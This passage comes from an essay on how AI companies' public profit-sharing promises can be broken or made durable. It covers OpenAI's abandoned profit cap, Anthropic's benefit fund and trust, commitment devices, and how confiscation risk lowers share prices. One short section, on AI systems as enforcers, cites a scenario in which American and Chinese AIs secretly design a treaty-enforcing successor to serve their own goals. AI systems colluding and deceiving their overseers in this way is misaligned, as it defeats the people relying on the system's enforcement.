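OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower limits. Microsoft invested in July 2019 but was not part of the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so the 100-times limit did not automatically apply to it. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment doubles about every four years and passes 600 times within ten. An investment that grew by less than 20% a year would never reach its cap. The change drew little public attention, though it could have postponed the nonprofit's share indefinitely.

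In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the partnership into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Investors would own ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. The nonprofit would also receive shares, but it would no longer oversee the business. OpenAI said that it needed far more capital than it had expected and that investors providing that much money wanted conventional shares. Investors in the October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, and the Japanese firm SoftBank could reduce its 2025 investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

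Critics objected first to the nonprofit's loss of control. Buyers normally pay extra for a controlling stake, and Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that this premium alone was worth at least $30 billion to the nonprofit, according to The Markup (2025). On 9 April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in May that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)).

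By then OpenAI had abandoned the full split. The Decoder reports that OpenAI announced a new plan that month, under which the nonprofit would still control the public benefit corporation but the profit cap would be removed. Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

### Who could enforce the cap

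OpenAI made its promise for the benefit of humanity, but members of the public generally cannot sue a charity over how it handles its assets. The investors, who were parties to the contracts, stood to gain if the cap was removed. The nonprofit owned the excess profits and could have refused to give them up. But its directors also controlled the company that wanted the change, and they approved the final terms unanimously.

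State attorneys general supervise charities for this reason. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The state's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has similar authority over charitable assets there.

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review of the conversion on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank. She and California Attorney General Rob Bonta pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. They had considerable leverage because a lawsuit could have delayed the conversion past the investors' deadlines.

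In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the new structure. In return, OpenAI made commitments that the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out:

- The nonprofit holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs its approval to change the mission or sell major assets.
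- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of an AI model.
- The company must give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and staff free of charge.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a reduction in its Class N rights.
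- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

These powers are substantial, and the first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. But the agreement does not restore the cap. It states that California relied on the exchange being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The attorneys general therefore treated the claim on extreme profits as an asset that the nonprofit could trade away at a fair price. The nonprofit's board may also choose to give up its Class N stock.

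Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued for $150 billion to enforce OpenAI's original purpose. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### What the nonprofit received

OpenAI completed the exchange on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Employees and other investors received 47%. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), roughly ten times the $13 billion or so it had invested. If Microsoft's limits had averaged nine times its investment, it could never have received more than about $117 billion, but its new shares have no limit on returns.

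The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. The number of shares increases with the price, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but OpenAI has not published the full formula. At the end of 2025, the foundation's rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion and its existing shares $140.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

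The warrant looks like a partial substitute for the cap, since both favor the nonprofit when the company does extremely well. But the nonprofit has to wait until 2040, so if OpenAI's shares rose twentyfold by 2030 and then fell back, the warrant might pay nothing.

### The cap compared with the stake

As a simplified example, suppose investors had put in $10 billion in total, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and nobody else had a claim. Under the cap, they would receive the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the nonprofit would receive the rest. With the 26% stake that replaced this claim, the nonprofit instead receives 26% of the company's value, whatever that is. This example leaves out the warrant and later share issues.

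| Total value | Nonprofit under the cap | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

If V is the total value in trillions of dollars, the two are equal when V − 1 = 0.26V, which gives V = 1/0.74, or about 1.35.

The real limits were probably much lower than $1 trillion in total. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of about $272 billion by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine but considers it too low, and OpenAI had raised more money since. With Levine's figure, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI were worth $368 billion. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time of the exchange, and at that value the cap would have given the nonprofit $228 billion instead of $130 billion.

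Even with the higher limits in the table, the nonprofit's old claim still had value when the company was worth $500 billion, because the company might still grow. If the company had a 10% chance of ending up worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance of staying at $500 billion, the nonprofit would get an average of $900 billion under the cap and $377 billion from the stake. The nonprofit gets more on average under the cap whenever the chance of reaching $10 trillion is above about 2%.

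This assumes that investors would honor the cap when trillions of dollars depended on it. At $10 trillion, the foundation's stake has the higher expected value only if the cap is less than about 29% as likely as the stake to pay out. That is possible, given how easily the cap disappeared when much less money was involved. The foundation's shares may be safer because other investors own similar stock, and a company that withheld dividends from the foundation would normally have to withhold them from those investors too.

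### The arguments for and against the exchange

OpenAI said it adopted the new structure mainly to raise enormous sums and to give the nonprofit money it could use sooner. Taylor (2025), the chair of the board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades for investors to reach their profit limits, or never received anything.

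Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on shares without a profit cap. But OpenAI could have sold them those and kept the cap on existing investments. He argues that OpenAI gave existing investors, including Microsoft, hundreds of billions of dollars for nothing. Investors could have threatened to take their money back, but the company's valuation had more than doubled since many of them invested, so few would have wanted a refund.

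He estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps over $500 billion. The higher figure exceeds the market's valuation of the entire company, so it requires a far more optimistic forecast than investors were making. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, likewise argues that the nonprofit was entitled to the vast majority of future profits and gave most of them up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

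OpenAI's need for capital explains why it wanted simpler shares, and it raised $122 billion within about five months. That need doesn't explain why the nonprofit should receive only 26%. Altman's point about competition also weakens his case, because if competition made extreme profits unlikely, the cap would rarely have cost investors anything, and they should have given little to remove it. The critics are right that the public lost most of its claim on an extreme windfall, although their dollar estimates are very uncertain.

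O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company rich enough to owe a windfall might be too powerful for a court to control. OpenAI's cap failed much earlier, before there was any windfall to collect, when the company still needed investors' money and investors could ask it to change the promise.

### The foundation and the delayed share sale

OpenAI's later fundraising has probably reduced the foundation's percentage stake. Bloomberg reported the completed round on 1 April in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If the foundation held 26% beforehand and bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22%. The stake still rose in value, to more than $180 billion by OpenAI's estimate in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The 5% public stake that OpenAI has reportedly suggested could dilute the foundation a little further.

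The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. It approved another $1 billion in the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out several hundred million of that, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, but most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it would probably have to sell some to spend that much.

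A stock market listing would make selling shares easier, but OpenAI has postponed it. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of concern about AI safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, attributes the delay partly to weak demand from investors. OpenAI was still trying to raise $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, down from the $30 billion it sought in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

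Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its entire stake in OpenAI and still control the company, because its Class N stock lets it choose the directors. She belongs to a coalition that has asked the US securities regulator to make OpenAI explain this to future shareholders. She also reports that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into the company.

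It is less clear whether the foundation would use its control against the company. When the new structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. One coalition leader asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Mowshowitz thinks the control rights are fairly strong on paper, but he expects constant pressure to weaken them, as happened with the cap.

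## Ways to make a sharing promise hard to break

OpenAI dropped its profit cap with the agreement of a nonprofit whose directors also ran the company. A company can make a promise harder to break by letting the people who would lose from a change veto it. It has to do this early, while it still needs investors, staff or public goodwill.

The table lists seven kinds of commitment, starting with the one that depends most on the promisor's later goodwill.

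| Device | Whom it binds | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody, in most cases | A change of mind |
| Board policy | Managers and staff | A vote of the board |
| Charter clause with a supermajority | Directors and a bare majority of shareholders | A larger vote, or moving the business to another company |
| Irrevocable trust with outside trustees | The company and its owners | Trustees who give in, or a company that shrinks the trust's stake |
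| Shares given to individuals now | Everyone who obeys property law | Early sales, dilution, tax |
| Custody in several countries | Any one foreign government | Governments that act together, or the company's home state |
| Constitutional protection | Legislatures | Amendment, a narrow court ruling, open disobedience |

### Pledges and board policies

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil" had no legal force, even though Google printed it in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale. A company that breaks such a pledge risks only its reputation. In the same article, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test of Anthropic's promises to come when providing the public benefit becomes costly.

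Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Much of that depends on its seven founders' revocable pledges to give away 80% of their holdings. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, each founder holds about 240 million shares, so the pledges cover about 1.3 billion shares, or 8% of the company. The company's public benefit fund accounts for another 5%. That leaves about 7% for employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts, though Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

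These founders would lose less power by keeping the pledge than most founders would. A company they own together holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still help decide how that special share votes.

A board policy is somewhat stronger than a pledge because managers and staff have to follow it. It can stop a finance department from quietly skipping a payment, but it does not restrain the directors, who can change it.

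### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

The new fund is mostly a board policy, although it already holds shares. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, and said the board could add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline".

That wording allows two readings. If each step is measured from the last one, the share price has to reach 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, then 3.375 times. If every step is measured from the original baseline, the price only has to reach 1.5, 2 and then 2.5 times that baseline. The table shows the most the fund could hold under each reading, at 2 percentage points per step.

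| Share price compared with baseline | Steps that compound | Steps from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 step, 7% | 2 steps, 9% |
| 3 times | 2 steps, 9% | 4 steps, 13% |
| 5 times | 3 steps, 11% | 8 steps, 21% |
| 10 times | 5 steps, 15% | 18 steps, 41% |

The registration document that Anthropic filed for its stock market listing allows an addition "each time our share price appreciates 50% above the prior share price milestone", as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Because each milestone is 50% above the last, the steps compound, and a tenfold rise in the share price yields five of them.

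The first milestone is the listing price, which Anthropic (2026) set at $83 in November. The board could make its first addition at $124.50 and its fifth at about $630, while a sixth would require about $945. The price has to close above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, so a brief spike would not count.

Even 15% is slightly too high, because each step creates new shares equal to 2% of the existing total, which also makes the total larger. A fund that started with 5% would hold about 14% after five steps. The listing has also diluted the first 5%. The fund's 846.8 million shares were 5% of the company in June, but Anthropic sold about 1.4 billion new shares in November, which alone would reduce the stake to about 4.6%.

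### Who could undo the fund

The filing leaves each 2% addition to the board's discretion, so the board can prevent any of them by doing nothing. Until it approves a separate governance structure, the board also decides what the fund gives away, and the fund may donate or sell the shares it already holds. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company, and the owner of such a company can normally dissolve it and take back what it holds.

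Anthropic does not count the fund's shares as outstanding in its accounts while the subsidiary holds them. This makes sense because the fund belongs to Anthropic, and so indirectly to its shareholders, who give something up only when shares or money leave the fund. At $830 a share, the original block would be worth about $703 billion, and the board would still be free to keep it.

It is unclear whether stockholders ever voted on the fund. The October announcement made the 5% subject to their approval, but the filing eight days later said that Anthropic had already contributed the shares and did not mention a vote. A vote now would add little protection, since the founders' special share can decide any ordinary stockholder vote by itself.

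Nobody outside Anthropic has a right to the money. The company has suggested large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI, but has not named recipients who could sue. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission and the people it affects against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over how the directors do this.

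Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could switch between kinds of giving, a reasonable aim for a company that does not yet know whom AI will hurt most. But it could have kept much of this flexibility by giving the shares to outside trustees with a broad charitable purpose. As it stands, the fund shows what Anthropic intends but gives the public no enforceable claim.

### Charters and trusts

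A company can write a sharing rule into its charter and require, for example, 80% of the votes to change it. This would restrain Anthropic's founders, whose 50.1% of the votes is enough to pass an ordinary resolution alone. To reach 80%, they would also need about 60% of the public's votes, compared with about a third to reach two-thirds. The rule also has to cover mergers and sales, because otherwise the owners could move the business into a company without it.

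The state where a company is incorporated can also weaken its charter by changing corporate law. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote before a public benefit corporation could become an ordinary company. In 2020 it reduced this to a simple majority, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold.

A company can make a sharing promise harder to break by transferring shares to an irrevocable trust. The trustees must use the shares for a stated purpose, and the company cannot take them back. The promise could still fail if the trustees defer to the company that appointed them, or if the company dilutes their stake and pays no dividends.

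Anthropic has a trust that controls votes rather than wealth. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes it as the company's main addition to the public benefit corporation form. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they hold a special share that elects four of the seven directors. The founders control the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. If all seven directors vote, those three cannot empty a sharing fund without support from at least one director elected by the trust.

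*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for indefinitely renewable one-year terms. This keeps the founders from picking the trustees directly. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. They could replace directors who raided the fund but could not stop them from raiding it.

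The trust's own powers are also revocable. Before the listing, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change them without the trustees' consent, and the required majority grew as the trust gained power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that lets them vote only on limited matters.

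The trust is harder to undo than the founders' pledges, because each founder can drop a pledge alone. Employees who believe in the mission might refuse to weaken the trust, and about half of them have pledged shares of their own. But they also own shares that would rise in value if Anthropic gave less away.

A company can also get around outside guardians without changing their powers. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales. It later spun off all its ice cream brands, so that, according to Fortune (2026), the board could never impose costs on Unilever again. An AI company could similarly move its best model into a business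 that its trustees do not oversee.

### Individual owners, foreign custody and constitutions

Giving people shares now removes the need for trustees and gives millions of voters a reason to resist a seizure. But many owners may soon sell, as the samurai did. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and others put them into investment funds that collapsed. A twenty-year ban on sales would delay such selling, but it would also prevent owners from selling if they saw a seizure coming.

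Owners can also hold assets in several countries, so that no single government can freeze everything. In 1940, as Germany invaded the Netherlands, the electronics firm Philips moved its legal seat to the Dutch colony of Curaçao. It had also put its American business under an American trustee. These steps helped keep its foreign assets out of German control, but its factories in Eindhoven came under German control.

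Shares in an AI company have the same weakness as those factories. A custodian in Zurich can keep a perfect record of who owns them, but the company's home government could cancel the shares or take over the business. Foreign custody works better for cash, data centers and copies of model weights, which can be held abroad. The countries holding them must also be unlikely to act together. Russia had spread its reserves across several Western currencies, but that did not protect them from the freeze.

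A constitution can protect a claim against an ordinary majority of lawmakers. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But the wording has to cover the payment people depend on. Since 1976 Alaska's constitution has barred legislators from spending the principal of the state's oil fund, but it does not guarantee the yearly payment to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that payment. A state senator sued, and Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the payment needed the legislature's approval like any other spending.

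Even an explicit guarantee can fail once the recipients lose their political power, as it did for India's princes.

### Who controls the capital

Philip Trammell and his Epoch AI colleague Anson Ho compare sharing schemes by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange them in this order, from least control to most:

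- Philanthropy: the owners of robots give some of their income away each year, and recipients control nothing.
- Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash, and people influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them.
- A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- Universal basic capital: each person owns shares, with the dividends and perhaps the votes that come with them.
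- Universal basic capital with shut-off devices: each person owns particular machines or buildings and can direct, stop or even destroy them.

The order is approximate, because a democratic fund that votes aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of small shareholders who rarely vote.

Shut-off devices are meant to give people the kind of leverage that workers get from strikes. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could organize and strike. If robots did all the work, people could no longer threaten to strike, but they could use the devices to switch off some of the capital. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be extremely dangerous.

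The earlier calculation for England shows how such a device could deter a seizure. In one example, a ruler seized property worth 100 because the benefits he would lose were worth only 57 to him. If the owners could first destroy at least 43% of the property, he would gain no more than 57 by seizing the rest, so he would have no reason to do it.

The owners' threat to destroy their machines works only if the ruler believes it. Owners who depend on the machines for food might not dare to carry it out, and police could arrest people before they reached the switch. The state could also build new machines without the switch until the old ones no longer mattered. An angry or criminal owner might also shut down a hospital.

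Trammell and Ho also give a reason to doubt that people need such devices. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work is not highly valued, including elderly and disabled people. The rich could keep paying for this support because each would punish the others for cheating. Today, if one of them evades taxes, the taxes the others pay fund the courts that pursue the evader. Nothing rules out a similar arrangement after human work has lost its value.

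This is good evidence that governments do not abandon people as soon as they stop working, but weaker evidence about how a state would treat people if it needed nobody's work. Pensioners vote, and most have worked and have children who work now. People with lifelong disabilities are a closer comparison, but they too live in countries where relatives and sympathetic voters pay taxes and staff the government. Trammell and Ho accept that some shock could upset the arrangement, and they note that the same reasoning could justify relying on philanthropy forever, which nobody seems to propose.

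There are three arguments for a state to give people capital instead of cash they could use to buy shares. People who grew up able to earn a living might save too little. Wide ownership also protects everyone from a few owners with enormous power, but each buyer would consider only part of that benefit and so might buy too few shares. Finally, a large public fund could invest more cheaply and buy into private companies that small savers cannot. These arguments support giving people capital, but they don't settle whether the state or the citizen should hold it.

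### Open Global Investment

Most of these schemes serve the citizens of one country. In a 2025 paper, Nick Bostrom proposed Open Global Investment, which would let foreigners share in the gains. Private companies would develop AGI under their home governments' safety rules, and people and governments anywhere could buy shares in them. Other countries would then have less reason to race against a leading company or sabotage it, because they would own part of it.

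Foreign investors might fear that the host government would seize their shares once the technology worked. Bostrom responds mainly by comparing shares with the alternatives. A secret national project would give foreigners nothing to own, and a new international agency would have to write its own rules and earn trust in them. Shares are already backed by company law, courts and established habits of respecting property. He therefore thinks shares could reassure foreigners more than a newly invented arrangement would, though they would not remove the risk.

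The comparison is fair, but much of the record behind it comes from governments that wanted more foreign investment later. American shareholders would help protect foreign ones only if a seizure threatened both groups, and a government could easily take only the foreigners' shares. Foreigners who supply something essential are in a stronger position. According to Zinner, an affiliate of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was one of the seven companies that bought non-voting Anthropic shares when Anthropic listed. If the US government took those shares, Taiwan could respond by restricting chip exports, as long as American companies still needed the chips. A saver in Lagos with a few shares has no such power, and most of the world's poor could not afford to buy any shares.

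### AI systems as enforcers

AI systems that took over the jobs of officials, bank clerks and police might enforce laws and contracts more reliably than people do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, who also led the Windfall Clause report, and three co-authors propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owner or a government. Such an agent would refuse an executive's order to hide profits from a public fund, as an honest accountant would.

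Law-following AI agents would make it harder to break the law but no harder to change it. If Congress cancelled a claim, as it cancelled the gold clauses in 1933, the agents would presumably carry out the cancellation. They also would not enforce the Anthropic founders' pledges, because the law lets the founders withdraw them. And unless outsiders could check which model was running, an owner could retrain an agent or replace it with one that would break the law.

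Two parties who distrust each other could build an AI together to enforce their agreement. For example, a company and a citizens' fund could jointly train a system to control the account that receives the company's revenue. Both would inspect the code and the training, and neither could change the system without the other's key. The system would pay the fund its share automatically, so the fund would not have to win a lawsuit against a company richer than most governments.

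The side with better engineers might hide a flaw in such a system. Assadi sees the same danger when two AIs build a third. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, American and Chinese AIs design a successor to enforce a peace treaty and secretly make it serve their own goals. The company could also send its revenue through a different account. To prevent that, the enforcer would need power over more of the company, which would make any hidden flaw more dangerous.

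Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI could make institutions last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Human institutions change because people die, forget what a rule meant or come to want something else. Computers can store an AI that understands the original rule, keep copies in many places and correct errors in each. When a new dispute arose, officials could ask the stored AI what the people who wrote the rule had intended. They could also reset the AIs in use to the stored version before their goals drifted. This assumes that people can make AIs pursue the intended goals, and that no outside power is strong enough to destroy the system.

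Such a system would preserve bad rules as well as good ones. If it permanently enforced today's share registers, it would lock in today's very unequal ownership. A dictator could use the same methods to stay in power after every human opponent had died. Nobody could correct an unbreakable promise if, for example, a fund's founders had failed to foresee who would need its help.

A procedure for amending the promise would reduce this danger, but the promisor might use it to avoid paying. That risk depends largely on who must approve an amendment. England's lenders were safest when their allies could block a default. A sharing contract could similarly let the company increase the payment on its own but require the recipients' consent to cut it. Anthropic cannot give its fund's recipients this veto until it decides who they are.

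## What the risk of confiscation does to the value of a share

No charter, trust or veto removes the risk of seizure altogether, so a buyer must decide how much to discount a share for it. The discount depends on how likely seizure is and how much the holder would get back. It also depends heavily on when the seizure would happen.

### A formula for the price

Suppose a share pays a dividend of D over the next year, the dividend grows at a yearly rate g, and buyers want a yearly return of r. The confiscation hazard, h, is the chance in any year that somebody seizes or cancels the share. The recovery, R, is the fraction of the share's value that the holder gets back if that happens.

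If the share costs V, the holder expects to receive D during the year and to see the price rise by gV. Against this, there is a chance h of losing (1 − R)V. Buyers will pay the price at which the expected gain equals the return they want:

rV = D + gV − h(1 − R)V

Solving for V gives

V = D/(r − g + h(1 − R)).

With a dividend of D = 4, a discount rate of r = 8% and a growth rate of g = 4%, a share with no risk of confiscation is worth 100. A 2% annual hazard of confiscation lowers the price to 67 if shareholders would recover nothing, and to 80 if they would recover half the share's value. The table applies the formula to other hazards.

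| Yearly hazard | Price, nothing recovered | Price, half recovered | Chance of lasting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89 | 94 | 86% |
| 1% | 80 | 89 | 74% |
| 2% | 67 | 80 | 55% |
| 5% | 44 | 62 | 21% |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 4% |

Compensation is worth much less if it comes late. At an 8% discount rate, half the share's value paid twenty years after the seizure is worth only 11% of that value on the day of the seizure, so the price at a 2% hazard would be 69 instead of 80.

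The same hazard lowers a share's price more when its profits lie far in the future. A share with a dividend of 2 that grows at 6% is also worth 100 without the hazard, but a 2% hazard halves its price. Most AI shares are like this, because their buyers pay mainly for distant profits.

### Seizure during a boom

The formula assumes that seizure is equally likely every year. The oil nationalizations suggest instead that governments seize companies when they are most valuable. Suppose a share is worth 1 in ordinary times and 10 in a boom, and the chance of a boom is one in five. Its expected value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8. If half of such booms end in seizure without compensation, the expected value drops to 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.8.

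The overall chance of seizure in this example is only 10%. If seizure were unrelated to the boom, the share would still be worth 2.52. Linking the two makes the expected loss more than three times as large, and the loss comes in the boom, when holders were counting on a gain. If the boom happens and ends the wages of someone who bought the share to replace them, there is an even chance that they lose the share as well.

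Economists have a standard way to price losses that come when people are poorest. In a 2006 model, Robert Barro assumed a 1.5 to 2% chance each year of an economic disaster, based on twentieth-century disasters that cut output per person by 15 to 64%. Shares do badly in such disasters, when people most need money, so investors demand a high return on shares and accept a low one on safe bonds.

The risk of confiscation lowers a share's price more if seizure is likely to come when holders are also losing money elsewhere. Suppose seizure coincides with a 25% fall in holders' consumption. Under a common assumption about people's dislike of risk, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to them as before. A 2% annual risk of seizure therefore lowers the price as much as a 6.3% risk would if seizure were unrelated to their other losses. If buyers still want an 8% return on a claim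 that would survive, the share is worth 39, compared with 67 if the 2% risk were unrelated to those losses.

### Markets that disappeared

Historical average returns can hide the risk of confiscation through survivorship bias, because researchers find it easiest to collect prices from markets that stayed open. If surviving shares return 8% a year and governments seize 2% of all shares each year, owners as a group earn about 5.8%.

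Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices from 39 markets. Excluding dividends, American shares rose 4.3% a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, an investment grows about 23-fold at the American rate and does not quite double at the median rate. The sample includes Hungary and Poland, where communist governments took over most companies after the Second World War. But confiscation explains only part of the gap. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, the NBER's summary of an earlier version of the paper, also lists war, political upheaval and financial crises.

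Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty studied 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019, including periods when markets closed. With dividends, the compound return after inflation was 0.37% a month (about 4.5% a year), compared with 0.50% a month (about 6.2% a year) in the United States, according to a summary by CXO Advisory. They estimated a 12% chance that someone who held a developed country's shares for 30 years would lose purchasing power.

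*Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) puts the return on American shares since 1900 at 6.6% a year after inflation, and reports that shares beat bonds and short-term government bills in all 21 countries with continuous records. That comparison excludes countries whose records were interrupted. Investment Officer, a financial news outlet, reports that Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's database shows total losses in Russia in 1917, China in 1949 and Russia again in 2022. The 2022 loss fell on foreigners, who could no longer sell, while Russian investors were trading in Moscow again within a month.

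These records give a rough estimate of the yearly risk of losing a whole market. The 21 continuous markets, together with Russia until 1917 and China until 1949, had two total losses in about 2,700 years of combined history, or 0.07% a year. Adding Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania, which all lost their markets by the late 1940s, raises the figure to about 0.2%. At that rate, the share worth 100 would still be worth 95. The risk is higher for a single company. Nearly all of this history also comes from states that needed investors' money and people's work.

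### AI and asset prices

Market prices might show whether investors expect AI to change this. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is the best place to look. People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. Using growth forecasts from many countries, they estimate that real rates rise by roughly half a percentage point when expected growth rises by one point.

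They find shares harder to interpret, partly because a government might nationalize a company that developed transformative AI. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future profits. In the formula, if growth rises from 4% to 10% and the return buyers want rises from 8% to 16%, the share's value falls from 100 to 67, even if buyers see no risk of seizure.

Fear that every claim will fail should raise interest rates, much as fear of death does, because saving is pointless if nobody will honor the claims. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low in January 2023, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or the market was wrong. By the same logic, the low rates were evidence that investors did not expect general confiscation.

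More recent evidence points the same way. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Growing fear that all financial claims would fail should have raised yields instead. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern. But yields could have fallen for several other reasons, such as newly rich shareholders buying more safe bonds, and these might have masked a small rise in fear.

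Very good and very bad futures can also look alike in market prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show in a simple model that investors price human extinction and unlimited abundance identically, because extra money is useless in both. The 2026 version partly avoids this problem by comparing two assets that pay on the same date. If a future where money is useless becomes more likely, both prices fall in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change.

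That method could detect fear of a selective seizure. If investors thought the government might take AI shares but not others, AI shares should become cheaper relative to other shares with similar prospects. Similarly, the gap between the Paris and London prices of tsarist bonds revealed hopes of a French bailout. But the method cannot detect fear that all claims will fail together. An investor who expects that no claims will be enforceable has no claim worth buying, and cannot profit by betting against shares because nobody would pay out on the bet.

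Even a selective fear is hard to infer from one price. In the earlier example, a price of 67 could reflect a 2% yearly hazard of confiscation, or a required return of 10% with no hazard. If buyers were certain that the government would seize the share in 30 years, they would pay about 68, because dividends paid before then make up about two-thirds of what the share would be worth without the seizure.

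### AI shares as insurance

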